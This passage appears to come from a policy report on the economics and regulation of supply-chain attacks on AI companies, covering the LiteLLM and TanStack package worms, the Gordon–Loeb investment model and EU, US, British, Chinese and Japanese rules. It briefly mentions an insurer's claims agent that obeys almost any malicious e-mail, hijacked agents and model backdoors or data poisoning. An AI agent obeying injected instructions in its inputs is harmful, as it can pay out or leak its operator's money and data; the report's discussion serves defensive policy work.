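The motives of TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, are less clear. Liska told Wired that the group was "definitely financially motivated", but that it was hard to tell whether its attacks on Iranian systems had a real political purpose. The attribution to North Korea doesn't cover TeamPCP. The public evidence therefore shows that state-backed hackers attack packages that AI companies rely on, but not that any state has tried to damage a national economy through its AI systems.

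### Why the losses may stay small

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the largest estimates. Most loss figures come from victims, who may want to reassure investors, or from companies that sell security or insurance. The figures are also often very imprecise. Estimates of losses from the Morris worm differed by a factor of 100, and the highest loss in Lloyd's payments scenario is seven times the lowest. Loss figures can also be too low. Most of the organisations exposed in the March 2026 campaign have never said publicly what it cost them, and nobody has estimated the value of the secrets that may have leaked from Mercor.

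Cyber attacks have also had little visible effect on national output. The $10 billion in damage from NotPetya was about 0.01% of world output in 2017. The computer scientist Sheldon Jacobson argues in The Star's *Today's cybersecurity systems are not ready for AI* that AI now puts the entire digital economy at risk, but he concedes that this economy has proved "remarkably robust". Much lost output is also recovered later, for example when a factory catches up on its orders.

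One exception to this record came in September 2025, when a cyber attack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for several weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and counted over 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers and dealers. Britain's statistics office calculated that the fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off national output that month. The lasting effect was small because production recovered after the factories reopened. An attack on a shared AI provider could affect more of the economy than an attack on one manufacturer, because the provider could have customers in every industry.

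The sceptics' strongest argument may be that companies can change suppliers. Meta could leave Mercor partly because several competitors offer similar services. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI was moving away from Scale AI, another big supplier of training data, even without a malware attack. The NotPetya study also supports this argument, because customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered larger losses.

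Changing suppliers is much harder when everyone has to do it on the same day. If a model provider with 10% of the market stopped, its competitors would have to increase their output by about 11% to serve all its customers. With a 40% share, the increase would be two-thirds, and competitors couldn't build the data centres quickly enough. A gateway such as LiteLLM makes it easy for one company to switch between models, but it also becomes another supplier that thousands of companies share.

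## Who should pay for protection, and what do governments require?

When malware reaches thousands of companies through one gateway, the gateway's developer pays to clean up its own systems but usually not theirs. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. A company has little reason to count such costs when it sets its security budget, so it tends to spend less than would be best for everyone.

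### Why companies spend too little

The gap is widest for free software. In 2024 the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that writing the world's widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion, but $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own. Little of that value reaches the people who maintain the software. In a survey by the software company Tidelift the same year, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid for the work.

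No single user of a software package has a good reason to pay for its security alone. Suppose 10,000 companies use a package, and each expects to lose $1,000 a year to malware in it. A security engineer who costs $200,000 a year could halve those losses, saving the companies $5 million a year in total. But any one company would save only $500, so none hires the engineer. If they shared the cost, each would pay $20 a year.

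Companies can also spend too much on protection. When attackers choose victims one by one, better defenses at one company may send them to another, so some spending only moves the crime. A worm attacks whatever it can reach, so a company that keeps it out also protects the companies it would have reached next. Package worms spread this way and take any credential they find, so companies are more likely to spend too little on stopping them.

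### The Gordon–Loeb model

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland proposed a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer database. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it. The probability of a breach without extra security is v, the loss from a breach is ℓ, and the extra spending is z. The probability of a breach after that spending is S(z, v), which has to meet three conditions:

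- Information that is already perfectly safe stays safe, so S(z, 0) = 0.
- Spending nothing changes nothing, so S(0, v) = v.
- More spending always lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

The company chooses the z that maximises its expected net benefit:

(v − S(z, v)) × ℓ − z

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of breach functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where z is the amount spent, v is the probability of a breach with no added spending, and α and β describe how well the spending works. In both, the best investment is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of vℓ, the expected loss with no added spending, where ℓ is the loss from a breach.

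Baryshnikov and Lelarge later independently proved that the limit holds for any log-convex breach function, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Log-convex means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. The limit follows in four steps, where x is the share of the original risk that remains at the best investment.

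1. The remaining expected loss is xvℓ. The last dollar reduces it by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/(xvℓ) of what remains.
2. Every earlier dollar cut the risk by at least that fraction. Over all z dollars, the natural logarithm of the risk has therefore fallen by at least z/(xvℓ), so ln(1/x) ≥ z/(xvℓ).
3. Rearranging gives z ≤ vℓ × x ln(1/x).
4. The largest possible value of x ln(1/x) is 1/e, which it reaches when x = 1/e. So z ≤ vℓ/e.

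The limit can fail when protection works only if it is complete. If a $900,000 system would remove an expected loss of $1 million and anything cheaper would achieve nothing, the company should spend 90% of the expected loss. Some clean-up work after an infection also has to be complete to be effective. Aqua Security replaced other tokens, but one stolen token still worked, and that was enough to undo the effort.

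The model also implies that the most vulnerable systems shouldn't always get the most money. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes that, with one of the two families, protection becomes extremely expensive as v approaches 1, while protecting an already safe system brings too little benefit to justify the cost. If the insurer's agent obeys almost any e-mail, limiting what it can pay out may be a better use of money than trying to make it resist malicious instructions.

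In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company considers only its average loss over a single period, so a rare disaster gets no extra weight. The model also assumes that the attacker doesn't react to the company's choices. The 2025 paper relaxes one assumption by allowing attacks to cluster, as they do in waves of package worms.

### A company that bears a tenth of the loss

Suppose a company's expected loss from breaches is $1 million a year, and the expected loss to society as a whole, including the company, is $10 million. Suppose also that every $250,000 spent on security halves the risk of a breach. This relationship between spending and risk belongs to Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach functions.

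| | Best for the company | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $368,000 | $1,198,000 |
| Company's remaining expected loss | $361,000 | $36,000 |
| Society's remaining expected loss | $3,607,000 | $361,000 |
| Spending plus society's remaining loss | $3,975,000 | $1,559,000 |

Spending another $830,000 would save society over $3.2 million, but the company would get back only about $325,000 of that. A well-run company would therefore not spend the money, even if its managers understood the risk perfectly.

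The 37% figure is a ceiling, and companies shouldn't treat it as a target. For society's loss of $10 million, the ceiling is $3.7 million, three times the best amount to spend in this example. Gordon and Loeb's later work deals with this kind of gap. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) includes a version of their model with externalities and a paper on what governments could do.

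### Liability, standards, public money, insurance and procurement

A law that made the company pay for everyone's losses would give it a reason to spend the full $1.2 million. The company, which knows its own systems best, could choose the controls instead of officials. But a company can't pay more than it has, and if bankruptcy limited its expected bill to $3 million, it would spend only about $760,000. Courts would also struggle to assign blame. For example, Mercor lost data through LiteLLM, whose developers lost their publishing token through Trivy. Both tools are free, and developers who faced unlimited claims might stop giving software away.

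The EU is about to try a limited form of liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but companies can't claim for their business losses. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, though a manufacturer that builds it into a product is liable for the software's defects.

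Minimum standards apply before anything goes wrong, and enforcing them doesn't require tracing a loss to its source. They suit controls that almost every company should have, such as two-factor authentication. But attackers adapt faster than regulators. For example, all 84 malicious TanStack versions would have complied with a 2025 law requiring valid provenance records.

Public funding can reach maintainers who have no money to pay damages and no staff to fill in forms. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which the government set up for this purpose, had put over €23 million into about 60 open-source projects by late 2024. In the example of the 10,000 companies, a government could hire the engineer and recover the cost through taxes. But other countries would benefit without paying, and officials would have to guess which packages matter. The largest wave of the summer of 2026 started with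 keyv, a small storage package that few people would have made a priority. Even with funding, a maintainer might not find a second person to review changes.

Insurers can act as private regulators, since many require a security audit before they sell a policy and can charge careless companies more. The US Department of Homeland Security has argued that a strong insurance market would therefore reduce successful attacks. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) objects that the usual reasoning overlooks attackers, who respond to how well groups of companies protect themselves. Insurers are also reluctant to cover the losses that would matter most to a country. After the NotPetya attack, Merck's insurers refused to pay, calling it an act of war, and the two sides settled after years in court. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks.

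Governments can also set conditions when they buy software. This needs no new regulator, and a supplier that improves its product for one large customer usually improves it for everyone. But many software packages are free, so governments have no purchase contract in which to set conditions. Procurement rules can also turn into paperwork. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that federal suppliers attest to secure software development, which it considered burdensome, and let each agency decide whether to require it.

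None of these remedies covers the whole chain. Liability and standards suit companies that earn money from AI, while volunteers need public or shared funding. Insurance works best for losses that hit a few companies at a time.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's cybersecurity duties fall mainly on two groups.

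Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. This duty has applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not postpone it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, to make them resistant to attack. It explicitly includes data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, so it covers the backdoors that a package scanner would miss. But an amendment the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 delays this requirement until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates are exempt until somebody significantly changes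 their design, which gives companies an incentive to launch early.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI, so it may not cover the insurer's claims agent, even though the agent can have access to the company's money. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that pays ordinary claims.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers more of the software supply chain. It applies to software and hardware sold in the EU, which would include an agent that customers install on their own machines, but not to most purely online services. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to check the third-party components they use, provide security updates, and keep a list of at least the product's direct dependencies. Because LiteLLM is often installed as part of an agent framework, a manufacturer could meet that minimum by listing the framework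 without mentioning LiteLLM.

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines. Once a manufacturer learns of a severe incident, or of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. Stewards, the Act's term for foundations and companies that support open-source projects, have to report to the extent that they take part in development.

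Severe incidents include those that could introduce malicious code into a product or a customer's systems. Brombach (2026) adds in *CRA Reporting* that an incident in a manufacturer's own development environment counts only if it could compromise products in use. A stolen publishing token could do that, so a break-in like LiteLLM's in March 2026 would probably qualify. A 24-hour reporting deadline is too long to stop an infected version that PyPI freezes within three hours, but stolen credentials can stay useful for months, and early reports could help authorities warn the victims.

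Insurers in the EU have further duties as financial companies. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to manage the risks from their technology suppliers and report major incidents. It also lets regulators supervise suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. Their first list of such suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing the danger of many companies relying on the same supplier.

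### Promises and guidance in the United States

The American federal government relies mostly on advice and voluntary promises. In its 2024 secure development practices for generative AI, NIST, the national standards institute, recommended that companies verify where a model came from and scan it for malicious content before using it. In 2025, CISA and its partner agencies recommended signing training data and tracking its origin. Neither document binds private companies. Guidance on AI agents is less developed, and NIST began asking the public how to secure them only in January 2026.

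*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one. The order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and the government's review of powerful models is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

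Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

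The companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and a board committee should have met to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

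The accord has little to do with infected packages. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its aim as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls could catch a hijacked agent but would be less useful against malware that steals a developer's password. The accord also leaves out the smaller suppliers that attackers got in through in 2026, including TanStack, whose packages infected two devices at OpenAI.

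California has gone further with a law, in effect since January 2026, that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. A White House proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA that lists the proposal as not yet enacted.

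### The British code and the European standard

Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, built on it, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Several deal directly with infections:

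- Developers and operators follow secure supply-chain processes, and operators justify in writing any use of poorly documented or poorly secured models.
- Developers publish hashes of model components so that users can check them.
- An AI system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs.
- Developers record where and when they collected public training data, so that they can check it after a report of poisoning.
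- Developers and operators write and test a recovery plan.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Companies must follow it only if they have agreed to or if a law or contract requires it. An attacker who can replace a model file may be able to replace the published hash too, and the standard does not require a signature. None of its 13 principles is specifically about agents, although the limit on permissions would stop many of the attacks on them.

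### China and Japan

China has some of the strictest reporting rules. Since 2021 makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Since November 2025 operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators four hours. Faster reports help only if the recipient uses them for defence. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in 2023 that Chinese intelligence agencies could access the reported flaws. Security experts raised a similar concern about the Cyber Resilience Act, because a collection of unfixed flaws is valuable to thieves and spies. ENISA notes that authorities can delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances.

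China's rules for generative AI also bind the companies that offer it to the public. The rules deal mainly with training data and the output models may give users, and much less with malware in the software around the models.

Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes the technology and contains no penalties. The stricter Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 requires designated companies in sectors such as electricity and finance to submit plans to the government before they install important equipment or software, or hire someone else to run it. Japan has also designed a rating scheme for suppliers' security, in which a company can give itself three stars but needs outside certification for higher ratings. A large buyer could use the stars to choose suppliers without sending each one a questionnaire.

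The table compares how far the main rules reach.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Packages | Model files | Agents | Small suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for the most powerful models; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Only as part of a covered system | Yes, if the model or its use is covered | Only in high-risk uses | Yes, with simpler paperwork |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting is binding; other duties from December 2027 | Yes, if commercial | Unclear for weights sold alone | Yes, if sold as a product | Yes, but unpaid volunteers are exempt |
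| NIST and CISA guidance | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Still developing | Yes, if they choose |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not directly | Not directly | Partly | No, six large companies only |
| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Through limits on permissions | Yes, if they choose |
| China's reporting and AI rules | Binding | Mainly through reports of flaws | Mainly training data | Mainly what they tell users | Yes |
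| Japan's infrastructure screening | Binding for designated companies | Only as part of screened systems | Only as part of screened systems | Only as part of screened systems | Only through their customers |

### Controlling technology or protecting systems in use

In national strategies, "economic security" covers both keeping valuable technology away from rivals and keeping the systems a country already uses working properly.

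American policy has put more weight on restricting foreign adversaries than on requiring companies to secure their AI systems. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a matter of national security. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) identifies export controls, intellectual property protection and security screening as the plan's main tools against foreign adversaries. The plan also calls for AI that is secure by design and a centre for companies to share information about threats, but these measures rely on cooperation, while export controls have the force of law.

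Japan's infrastructure screening is an example of the second approach. The EU combines the two. Its 2023 economic security strategy lists technology leakage and threats to the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure as separate risks, and the Commission later named AI as one of the four technologies most likely to pose immediate risks.

Export controls on chips would not have stopped any of the package worms. LiteLLM would have passed a foreign-ownership check because it is an American company. Even a country that leads the world in chips could lose a week of insurance payments because of one stolen token.

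The two aims overlap where thieves can steal the technology itself. A rival that steals a model's weights gets a trained model without needing the chips to train it, although it still needs some chips to run it. A government that spends heavily on export controls therefore has a strong reason to make AI companies protect their weights.

### Do the rules reduce infections?

Nobody can say yet whether the EU's new laws work, because most duties in the Cyber Resilience Act start in December 2027 and three months of reporting is too short to judge by. Older schemes give some indication.

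Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies companies that use five basic controls, including prompt updates and limits on user access. According to the British government, organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of the difference is probably because careful managers are more likely to seek a certificate and would have had fewer incidents anyway. The figure also covers ordinary cyber attacks, most of which are simpler than an infected package.

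Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti measured the effect of a reporting duty more carefully in 2011. American states had adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers could compare identity theft before and after each law and between states. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. This reduction is worthwhile, but its size suggests that reporting duties alone won't close a gap as large as the one in the worked example.

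### The cost to volunteers and small companies

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, it estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion and that the law would reduce losses from incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. Even a sixth of the lower figure would cover the cost within about a year. However, the Commission was assessing its own proposal, and the companies that pay for compliance are often not the ones that save money.

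Open-source developers objected strongly to the first draft. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned that it could become liable for software it gives away. Lawmakers then exempted non-commercial developers and created the lighter duties for stewards, who do not face fines.

The Act may still affect volunteers, because manufacturers must check the components they use and may pass that work to the people who wrote them. In 2022, after a serious flaw in another project, a large company sent Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free download tool curl, a list of security questions to answer within 24 hours. He offered to answer once the company had bought a support contract. The Act could also help maintainers like him, because a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written.

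Some security costs don't shrink with a company's size. A $50,000 audit takes 0.005% of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 billion, but 5% of the revenue of one with sales of $1 million. The July amendment to the AI Act lets small companies simplify their quality paperwork and lowers the maximum fines for somewhat larger ones. This makes compliance cheaper, but a supplier with ten employees still needs somebody to review its packages and replace its credentials after an attack. A government could help directly, for instance through a shared service that checks packages and keeps approved copies. This would cost far less than having thousands of small companies each do the same work.
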